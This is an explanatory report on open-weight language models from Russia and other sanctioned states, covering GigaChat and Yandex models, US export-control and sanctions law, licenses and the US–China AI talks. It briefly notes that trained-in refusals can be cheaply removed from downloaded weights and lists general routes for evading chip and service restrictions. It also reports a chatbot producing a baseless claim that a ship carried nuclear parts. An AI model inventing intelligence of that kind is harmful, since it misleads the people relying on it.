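# Open-weight language models from Russia and other sanctioned states

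## Open weights, sanctions and the states concerned

An open-weight language model is an AI text system whose weights, the numbers set during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and change it. Chinese and American companies make the strongest of these models, and most of them are on Hugging Face, an American website that hosts models and data. Sanctions bar Russia, Iran and North Korea from buying most advanced AI chips and from using many commercial AI services, but it is much harder to stop them from downloading a public file. Russian firms also publish their own models. This raises the practical questions of how far these states depend on foreign work and whether any of them could upset an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

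### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program specifies which calculations to do and in what order. These calculations use the weights to turn a text into a prediction of its next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly everything gained from training is in the weights, and the program can't make useful predictions without them. Anyone who has both, and enough hardware, can run the model without asking its developer.

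*GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a model that the Russian state-controlled bank Sber released in July 2026, has 432 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 430 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights, about 28 billion, to process each token. A user needs enough memory for all the weights, but the amount of computing depends mostly on how many are used per token.

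Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and send customers only the output. They can close an account, block a country or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes weights gives up these powers. It can take down the download page, but copies already downloaded still work, and the license normally allows people to share them. *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, an earlier and smaller model from Sber's Hugging Face account, ai-sage, has an MIT license, which permits almost any use, including modification and resale.

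Outside users also publish altered copies. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* is one user's version of Sber's flagship, with most of its weights compressed to about four bits each. The user knew to keep the router, which picks the experts that handle each token, at its original precision, because damage there lowers quality without any visible error. A developer who wanted to take back a released model would have to find every such version and every disk that holds one, though it could still withhold its next model.

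"Open-weight" refers only to the weights. Many developers keep the training data and training code private.

### How a model is made

Training begins with pretraining. The developer starts from random weights and has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of errors. A model made this way, with no other developer's weights underneath, is "trained from scratch." Pretraining is usually the costliest stage. Its size is normally given in total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb is:

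total FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

By this rule a model with 30 billion active weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Initial training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. "Base model" can also mean any model that another developer starts from, which is often a base model in the first sense. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* collection has five entries, including the base model and a set of checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training. Outside developers can therefore start from the finished assistant or from an earlier stage of its training.

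Continued pretraining means further large-scale training of an existing model, typically on text in a language or field that the first developer neglected. Developers build on somebody else's weights mainly because this takes much less compute than training from scratch. Training the 30-billion-weight model above on another 100 billion tokens, say of Russian, would take about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the original run.

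Post-training comes later and uses far less text. The developer uses worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow instructions, reason in steps and refuse some requests. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes answers like those that score well more likely. Because the refusals come from training, anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training, often cheaply.

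Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It can take place during pretraining or post-training. Continued pretraining requires the other model's weights, but the simplest form of distillation requires only the teacher's written answers, so a developer can distill from a model it cannot download. If the teacher runs on its owner's servers, the owner may notice the traffic and cut it off, which cannot happen when the developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own machines.

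### Five kinds of dependence

The term "trained from scratch" describes only a model's starting weights. A model can also depend on foreign work for its design, training data, software and chips, and a developer may be quite independent in one of these areas and wholly dependent in another.

Sber trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch on its own text but borrowed parts of the model's design, meaning the way its calculations are arranged. ai-sage describes the model as "inspired by DeepSeek V3," from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The borrowed features include the mixture of experts, a way of storing earlier text in compressed form, and the prediction of several tokens at once. Sber's figures show that predicting several tokens at once speeds up generation by about 40%.

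Relying on foreign starting weights creates a much deeper dependence, because the borrower takes over the result of the foreign pretraining run. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a Russian reasoning model from the Moscow company T-Tech, has a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) adapted to Cyrillic, but T-Tech built the model on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Training data may be foreign because a foreign model wrote it. The best-known dispute over this involves China. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. If the accusation is correct, those companies depend on American models that they cannot download.

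In the model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the page describing the weights, Sber lists foreign software that can run the model: vLLM and SGLang, which American university researchers started; LMDeploy, from a laboratory in Shanghai; and TensorRT-LLM, from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Sber refers users to DeepSeek's guide for setup instructions.

Chips are the last of the five, and even China's access to them is restricted. After the November 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent speaks for the government that sets the restrictions. He also said that there had been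 few Chinese orders for the H200.

The difference among the five that matters for an agreement between governments is how much the foreign supplier can still withhold after the borrower has started.

| Foreign element | What the supplier can still withhold |
|---|---|
| Design | Only ideas that it has not yet published |
| Starting weights | Later versions; the downloaded one keeps working |
| Training data written by a foreign model | Access to a teacher on the supplier's servers, but not to a downloaded teacher |
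| Software | Licenses and updates for closed programs; very little for open-source ones |
| Chips | New chips, repairs and rented computing time |

### Which states, and why these

Export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technology may go to which countries or users, cut Russia, Iran and North Korea off from most advanced chips. The three countries' positions otherwise differ a great deal.

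Russia has a veto in the UN Security Council, so the sanctions on it come from a coalition that includes the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan. The coalition tightened them sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Much ordinary trade remains legal, and the heaviest measures apply to particular companies. In April 2022 the US Treasury blocked Sber, which means that Americans may not deal with it. Russia is the only one of the three states with companies that regularly publish large models.

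Iran has been under a US embargo on nearly all trade for decades, and its war with the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. The security company Recorded Future traces Iran's centralized AI strategy to a 2021 directive from Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader. The company's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that sanctions and isolation have severely limited the strategy's results. The company's analysts also found Iranian hacking groups using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, both American services.

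North Korea is under the tightest sanctions of the three. The UN Security Council has banned most of its trade, in resolutions that China and Russia both voted for. Very few North Koreans have access to the internet.

China also faces chip controls, but its role here is as a supplier of models and one of the two parties to any agreement. Three smaller cases are Belarus, Cuba and Syria, none of which is known for large models. Belarus is under much the same export controls as Russia, though Washington began to ease some of its other sanctions in 2025. Cuba has been under a US trade embargo since 1962. Researchers at the University of Havana have published a small model, Cecilia, which they trained further on Cuban texts. The United States ended its general sanctions program on Syria in June 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, but kept measures against Assad and his associates.

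### Where the US–China talks stand

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. After the May summit in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for keeping powerful models out of the hands of nonstate actors. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that there would be a dialogue between the two governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

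The United States and China settled the form of their dialogue at the September summit in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. "Super intelligence," or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets their announcements side by side. The two texts are almost identical and commit the governments to little more than exchanging views "on risks and benefits." *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts considered the steps important. The US trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda, according to Huxiu, and the two sides had not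 settled who decides what counts as a serious threat.

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

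According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The summit produced no other substantive result. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. The two governments still have no bilateral agreement that limits the development or release of AI models.

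Third states already complicate these modest arrangements. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help assess a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Iran was involved only as the supposed destination. Huxiu's account is based on a CNN report that cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the incident channel.

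A deliberate act could be harder to handle. Recorded Future judges that AI has so far made Iranian cyber operations faster and larger without giving them new capabilities. But the company warns that AI-written code lacks many of the traces, such as language and working habits, that investigators use to tie an attack to a known group. Washington or Beijing might therefore use a channel between them to raise an alarm about an attack that neither made. If the two agreed to stop releasing models above a certain strength, a developer in a third country could keep publishing them, building on weights it had already downloaded. Such a developer could be a spoiler, an actor that can make an agreement fail whether or not it means to.

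玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, proposed before the November talks that more countries should have a say in them. The US and Chinese leaders have taken joint positions on nuclear weapons in third states. In May they reaffirmed the goal of North Korea's denuclearization, according to a White House fact sheet reported by fnnews (2026), and in September both governments said that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

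## What sanctions stop and what they let through

Two American agencies enforce most of the relevant rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls, which apply to an item wherever it goes. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) handles sanctions, which forbid Americans to deal with particular people, companies and countries. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, explains in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) that the agencies keep separate lists, so a company on one is not necessarily on the other. The rules are much more effective at restricting chips than files that anyone can download.

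### Chips

An exporter needs a license from the US Commerce Department to send an advanced AI chip to Russia, Iran or North Korea, and can expect a refusal. The requirement applies to a reseller in Dubai as much as to Nvidia, and it also covers many foreign chips that depend on American technology. The Trump administration dropped much of its predecessor's chip policy in May 2025 but kept the older controls on Russia, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

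Sanctions are weakest against resale through countries that can buy freely, and resellers have brought some restricted chips into Russia through them. Commerce tightened the rules in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers now also need a license for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or is owned by one. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

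### Rented computing

When a Russian company rents chips in a Malaysian data center, the hardware never enters Russia. Until November 2026, the chip controls did not clearly cover such rentals. The new rule requires a license for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data center will use them to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies from Macau or from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. That group includes China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. The rule also applies to computing for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

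The rule also requires a data center operator to get its own license if it takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Morrison Foerster's second client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data center or in several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the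 threshold.

That is a lot of computing for a developer outside the leading group. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so they could train the earlier example's 30-billion-weight model, which needed 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about ten weeks. A Russian company that was a data center's only customer from the listed countries could therefore train a model of that size from scratch without triggering the rule. It could also rent from several unlinked data centers, though a single large training run is hard to split between them. A front company with no visible Russian owner could also avoid the rule, which relies on sellers and data centers to find out who their customers really are.

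Other laws narrow the gap. No American cloud company may serve a blocked party at any scale, and in October 2025 the European Union banned the sale of AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and Russian companies. Both restrictions largely fail to reach Chinese cloud companies running Chinese chips.

### Access to closed models

AI companies do much of the blocking themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the countries they serve, which exclude Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

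The law behind these lists varies by country. The US embargoes on Iran and North Korea cover services in general, so an American company needs an exemption or a license to sell a chatbot account there. The rules on Russia are more selective. The Treasury's June 2024 ban, published in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination*, covers IT consulting and design, plus support and cloud services for business-management and engineering software. A general chatbot does not clearly fit any of these categories, so the obstacle for an ordinary Russian user who is not a blocked party is mostly company policy.

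The blocks are easy to get around on a small scale. Providers infer a user's location from an internet address, a phone number and a payment card, and a user can disguise or borrow all three. Resellers in Russia have sold access to American models for rubles. OpenAI in 2024 and Google in January 2025 reported finding Iranian hacking groups on ChatGPT and Gemini, so even users of great interest to the US government get in. But providers can close these accounts once they find them, and a serious distillation effort is hard to hide because it creates heavy traffic.

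### Why export controls do not cover published weights

US export rules require licenses only for items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, which exclude published material. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting it on a public website is enough. Someone in Tehran therefore needs no Commerce Department license to download an American open-weight model, and the strict rules for Iran do not apply.

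The section has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under control, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception, which Commerce added in 2020, is a useful precedent for regulating one kind of public file without abandoning the general principle. Commerce has written no such exception for model weights.

Lawyers could still argue over whether license conditions count as "restrictions" on dissemination. Meta, for example, lets people redistribute its Llama models only if they pass on its terms. Commerce is not known to have argued that such terms are restrictions. The question doesn't arise for weights that a Chinese company publishes on a Chinese site, since in most cases these are not American exports.

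Separate rules forbid Americans to support certain weapons programs and foreign military intelligence services, even when the material involved is public. An American who published a model's weights would not break these rules simply because the Russian military downloaded them, but could break them by tuning the model for Russian military intelligence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its end

The United States came close to controlling some model weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule combined limits on large clusters of chips with a new control on closed-weight models. The new control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 55 times the compute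 in the earlier example.

Open-weight models were exempt at any size. So were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Commerce reasoned that there is little point in guarding a model when foreigners can download a better one. If a Chinese company published a stronger open model, weaker American closed models would therefore no longer be controlled. Developers had to work out for themselves whether their models were exempt or ask the government. The rule also covered some closed weights from foreign companies, if they came from data centers with controlled chips.

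None of this operated in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. But it did not formally rescind the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

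The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported, so US export law no longer has a category specifically for them. Unpublished weights are still subject to the ordinary rules on destinations and users, so an American company could not privately give a closed model to North Korea. Published weights remain outside those rules.

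### The exemption for information

The Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions* warns developers that OFAC's restrictions generally apply whether or not software is public, and that a person can break them without knowing it. Most downloads are protected by an exemption that Congress added to the main sanctions statute in 1988 and widened in 1994. It denies the president the power to block the import or export of "informational materials," such as books, films and news.

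In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos and messages. The Linux Foundation thinks that OFAC generally treats open-source code as informational material too, but adds that the office has given no clear guidance on open source. Applying the exemption to weights would be a further step, because weights are numbers that no person wrote and that nobody can read like code. No court is known to have ruled on whether the exemption covers them.

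The exemption covers only material that already exists. OFAC's regulations on Iran, for example, exclude unfinished works and substantive changes to existing ones. An American may therefore receive a finished program from a blocked party but may not commission a new one. The exemption also does not cover services that accompany the material, which makes cooperation on open software difficult.

### What an American may do with Sber's models

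US sanctions block Sber and any company it owns by half or more, whether or not OFAC names the subsidiary. Yet anyone can download Sber's GigaChat models from Hugging Face, an American company. The law is clear about financial dealings with a blocked party but much less clear about almost all other dealings.

An American needs OFAC's permission to buy access to GigaChat from Sber, pay Sber for support or accept money from it. This is settled law, and it applies even though the weights are free.

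**Downloading** a blocked party's model is probably legal, though that depends on lawyers' reading of the exemption. The Linux Foundation considers one-way receipt of existing code from a blocked party exempt, and downloading finished weights looks much the same. By the same reasoning, an American may modify the model independently, since the foundation's guide allows developers to improve an unsolicited patch (a small change to a program). The license complicates this, because sanctions forbid Americans to make contracts with a blocked party or deal in its intellectual property, and Sber's MIT license gives the user rights in Sber's work. Nobody appears to have tested whether accepting a free license offered to everyone falls under that ban.

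**Contributing code.** The foundation's advice is strictest here. A developer may take an unsolicited patch from a blocked party's employee and judge it on its merits, but discussing how to improve it could amount to a service. A patch that directly helps the blocked party's own product is also likely to cause problems. On this reading, an American should not work with Sber's engineers to make GigaChat run better in vLLM, one of the programs that Sber recommends for running it. Sber probably needs less of this help because GigaChat's design follows DeepSeek's, which these programs already support. No court has confirmed this cautious legal advice, but open-source projects have acted on similar advice. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements.

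**Hosting** is the least certain of the four. The exemption plausibly covers distributing the file itself. The Treasury took a similar view in September 2022, when it wrote that Americans could copy the open-source code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency program it had sanctioned, and put it online. But Hugging Face also gives Sber an account, storage, a page for announcements and a place to talk to users, which a strict official could call a service.

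American hosts have made different decisions about Sber. In April 2022 BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, had suspended accounts belonging to Sber's technology company and AI laboratory. Hugging Face still hosts Sber's account, ai-sage, and the Treasury is not known to have objected. The US government can also permit such services by license, as it did in January 2021 when it allowed GitHub to offer its full service to developers in Iran. If Hugging Face removed ai-sage, Sber could move the files to a Chinese or Russian site, which would be somewhat less convenient for Americans and make very little difference to Russians.

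Many users probably never consider sanctions rules. Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specializes in open-source licenses, said smaller companies usually ignore such rules because they lack the resources to analyze them, according to Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries*.

### Yandex is a separate case

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, also publishes models, but no US order is known to block it. Two US listings that seem to involve Yandex are for YooMoney, a payment company formerly called Yandex.Money, which Sber took over in 2020. Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions*, a Latvian database, shows that the United States blocked YooMoney on April 6, 2022, because of its links to Sber. Base's *OOO PS YANDEX.MONEY* shows the company under its old name on a narrower Treasury list that restricts certain kinds of financing.

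Other governments have acted against parts of the group or people close to it. Ukraine sanctioned Yandex's main operating company for ten years in April 2023, according to its anti-corruption agency, the NACP. Canada has listed Yandex Pay. Britain sanctioned Yandex Bank in June 2026, The Insider reported in *New UK sanctions list GRU officers and Russia's Yandex Bank*. In November the European Union listed Alexander Chachava, a co-owner of Yandex, according to CNews' *Европа ввела санкции против создательницы Wildberries и совладельца «Яндекса»* (2026). An asset freeze on one co-owner does not automatically extend to the whole company. An American developer who talks to Yandex's engineers or pays for a license therefore runs a much smaller legal risk than one who does the same with Sber, although a US listing could change that immediately.

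### What the licenses add

A license sets the developer's own conditions for using the weights, in addition to what the law requires. The MIT license, which Sber and DeepSeek use, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice on copies. Apache 2.0, which covers many of Alibaba's Qwen models, also grants patent rights, which a user loses by suing over patents in the work. Neither license mentions sanctions or excludes any country. A Russian bank therefore already has Alibaba's permission to use those Qwen models commercially, change them and sell the result.

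Meta's license for Llama requires users to obey trade-compliance laws. Meta also asks people who download Llama from Hugging Face for their name, country and employer, and the form records the location of their internet address. These requirements may deter a careful company, but they stop little else, because the license permits redistribution and other users have posted copies of Llama that require no form.

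Yandex's license for YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small model from 2025, reportedly allows free commercial use up to 10 million output tokens a month. At 500 tokens per reply, that is about 670 replies a day, enough for a trial or a small shop's help desk. Anyone who needs more has to reach an agreement with Yandex. The limit protects Yandex's sales and has nothing to do with sanctions.

No developer is known to have enforced a model license against a user in Russia, Iran or North Korea. The developer would first have to learn of the use, which can take place entirely on the user's own machines, and then find a court whose orders the user had to obey. The nearest example comes from China, where Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with ties to the military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta called any such use unauthorized and contrary to its policy, but is not known to have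 sued the researchers.

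## Russian models trained from scratch

Yandex and Sber have both published language models that they say they pretrained from random weights. Sber began with its ruGPT-3 models in 2020, and Yandex published the far larger YaLM-100B in 2022. Sber has since released several more models, some much larger than YaLM-100B. Sber's recent designs draw heavily on Chinese research, and language models that it has not named generated a large part of its training text.

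### The releases

Yandex released YaLM-100B in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The model has 100 billion weights and uses all of them on every token. Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *YaLM 100B*, the model's page on Hugging Face. Training used 300 billion tokens of English and Russian, and about a quarter of the data came from the Pile, an open English dataset, according to Analytics India Magazine. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Yandex claimed that this was the largest model of its kind freely available for English, according to Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022).

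YandexGPT 5 Lite, from February 2025, has only 8 billion weights, but Yandex trained it on about fifty times as much text as YaLM, so training took roughly four times as much computing. Featherless AI's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025), a page from a company that hosts open models, describes two stages. The first used 15 trillion tokens: 60% web pages, 15% code, 10% mathematics, and a remainder that included synthetic text and data from Yandex's own services. The second, which Yandex calls Powerup, used 320 billion selected tokens. For this stage, Yandex cut the share of web pages to 25%, raised the shares of mathematics and code, and extended the length of text the model can handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

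Around the start of April, Yandex released a version of YandexGPT 5 Lite tuned to follow instructions, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). The license sets a monthly limit on free commercial use and requires all disputes to go to courts in Moscow, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B License 2025*. Yandex did not publish the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, which it built on Alibaba's Qwen.

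The first open GigaChat model, Sber's 20B-A3B, came out in December 2024. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's developers, reports that it was pretrained on 9.5 trillion tokens. Sber kept its stronger models closed until November 2025, when it published a preview of its flagship, GigaChat 3 Ultra, and a small model called Lightning. Hipolito noted in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025) that the flagship was still in training. Version 3.1 followed in March 2026, and version 3.5, about 40% smaller, in July.

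| Model | Published | Total weights | Active weights | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | 100 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B | December 2024 | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | MIT |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | February 2025 | 8 billion | 8 billion | Yandex's own |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | November 2025 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | MIT |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | MIT |
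| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion | MIT |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | MIT |

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, also lists a later model, GigaChat 4, with 708 billion weights, 41 billion of them active.

### How GigaChat 3.5 works

Most layers of the model use a mixture of experts. Each of these layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert also handles every token. These numbers come from *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4*, an outside user's compressed version of the model. DeepSeek published this design of many small experts plus shared ones in early 2024, and Sber's developers credit DeepSeek in *GigaChat Family*.

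**Compressed attention.** To predict the next token, a standard model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. It stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, so a long document can fill the chips' memory. To save memory, some of GigaChat's layers use multi-head latent attention, another DeepSeek design from 2024. These layers compress each token's key and value into one short list and store only that.

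**Linear attention.** The other attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at Nvidia and MIT published in December 2024. Such a layer has no entry for each token. It keeps a single table of numbers, S, whose size never changes, and updates it at each token t:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here k is the token's key, v is its value and I is the identity matrix. The part in parentheses erases some of what the table held under that key, and the last term writes in the new value. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old table the layer keeps, and β sets how strongly the layer overwrites it. The work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long document, so Sber kept some layers of the other kind.

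According to the GigaChat team's announcement, the combination needs about a quarter as much cache per token as version 3.1. The model can handle texts 2.14 times as long in the same memory and produces about 20% more text under load.

Very large models tend to push much of their signal through a single token or feature, which keeps the numbers in range but is hard to control. To keep training stable, Sber added a gate after each normalization step (which rescales the numbers between layers) so that the model can adjust the scale directly. The gate multiplies the signal by twice a sigmoid, a function that starts out near 0.5, so at first it changes almost nothing. A plain sigmoid would have halved the signal from the start, according to Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* page.

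Two small extra components, called heads, predict the tokens that come after the next one. The main model then checks these predictions in a single pass and keeps those that match its own. Sber reports that one head makes generation about 1.5 times as fast and two make it up to 2.2 times as fast. In 2024, researchers at Meta proposed training models to predict several tokens at once, and DeepSeek used this method in its V3 model later that year.

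Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 with 8-bit numbers at every stage. These take half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers, and chips built for them calculate about twice as fast, but the coarser rounding can make a training run fail. DeepSeek had shown with V3 that the method works for models of this size. According to immers.cloud's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B*, Sber used DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for 8-bit arithmetic, in one stage of post-training for the small 3.1 model. For 3.5, the team wrote its own low-level programs, which still run on Nvidia chips newer than the A100, because the A100 has no 8-bit arithmetic of this kind.

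### The four stages of post-training

Sber calls the first stage "1.5" because it comes between pretraining and instruction training. In this stage, the model trains further on difficult material. For version 3.1, the company expanded this stage in mathematics, finance, medicine and several sciences.

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. The developers used about 250,000 of these for the 20B model, and professional trainers checked the dialogues for accuracy, safety and adherence to instructions.

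The third stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method from Stanford. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and trains the model to minimize this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

In this formula, π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before the stage began, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is again the sigmoid. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, if the worse one's probability drops faster. Sber's developers blamed this for made-up facts and instability in the 20B model. They gave the two answers separate values of β and added a term that rewards raising the better answer's probability.

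For version 3.1, they also built the preference pairs from answers written by the preview model, so that training addressed mistakes the model actually made. They had not used full DPO on the preview.

Version 3.5 is the first to add a fourth stage, online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new answers throughout training. Sber credits this stage with improving how well the model follows instructions and how it performs in head-to-head comparisons with other models.

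### What Sber calls its own

Sber bases its claim to originality mainly on combining Gated DeltaNet with DeepSeek's compressed attention. In its announcement, the team describes GigaChat 3.5 as the first open hybrid of the two with hundreds of billions of weights, and says the combination would not train reliably at that scale without Sber's stabilizing methods. Anton Frolov, who heads the bank's generative AI work, put the number of experiments at 1,500, more than double the earlier total, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*.

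"First" is true only in a narrow sense. Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with more ordinary attention in Qwen3-Next in September 2025. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi Linear, which pairs DeepSeek's compressed attention with a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, though in a model of only 48 billion weights. Sber followed the Chinese laboratories' approach and did serious engineering to make its version work at a larger size.

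The new design has a practical drawback. Sber instructed users of 3.5 to install proposed changes to vLLM and SGLang that the maintainers had not yet merged. The more Sber departs from Chinese designs, the more it needs help from foreign open-source projects. Sanctions make it legally awkward for Americans to provide that help.

### Testing "from scratch"

*GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, a code page from Salute Developers, the Sber unit that makes the models, says that the developers trained both without starting from anyone else's weights. According to AI-Radar, the announcement of version 3.1 said that the model was not a fine-tuned DeepSeek.

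The longest public accusation against Sber is *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (2025), in which the pseudonymous television showrunners Duo:Uno argue that GigaChat 2 and 3 are lightly altered copies of DeepSeek V3. The website LessWrong rejected the essay under its rules on machine-written text and the quality of new users' posts. The essay's evidence is weak but worth examining, because people often use the same arguments about other models.

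Duo:Uno points out that GigaChat 3's configuration file carries the label "deepseek_v3." Software uses this label to choose the code that runs the model, so any model with DeepSeek's design would need it, whatever its weights. Yandex's 8-billion-parameter model carries the label "llama" on Hugging Face for a similar reason.

The two models are also close in size. DeepSeek's has 671 billion weights and Sber's has 702 billion. But GigaChat has 64 layers to DeepSeek's 61, half as many attention heads and a different tokenizer. Duo:Uno treated these differences as a disguise for copied weights. That seems unlikely, because a developer who started from DeepSeek's weights would have had to rebuild the attention in every layer and then retrain the model to repair the damage. Valentin Mamedov, who leads GigaChat's pretraining, replied on the Russian site Habr that his team had taken the architecture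 but "by no means the weights."

The essay's last argument is based on GigaChat's behavior. The model answered some political questions in a way that Moscow would dislike and broke down when asked about Tiananmen Square. Duo:Uno assert that only copied weights would cause the breakdown, but they did not test this and never compared the weights. Text written by a Chinese model in the training data could explain the breakdown, and so could Sber's own training in what to refuse. Nearly two thirds of the web text behind Sber's 20B model was in English, which could explain the political answers.

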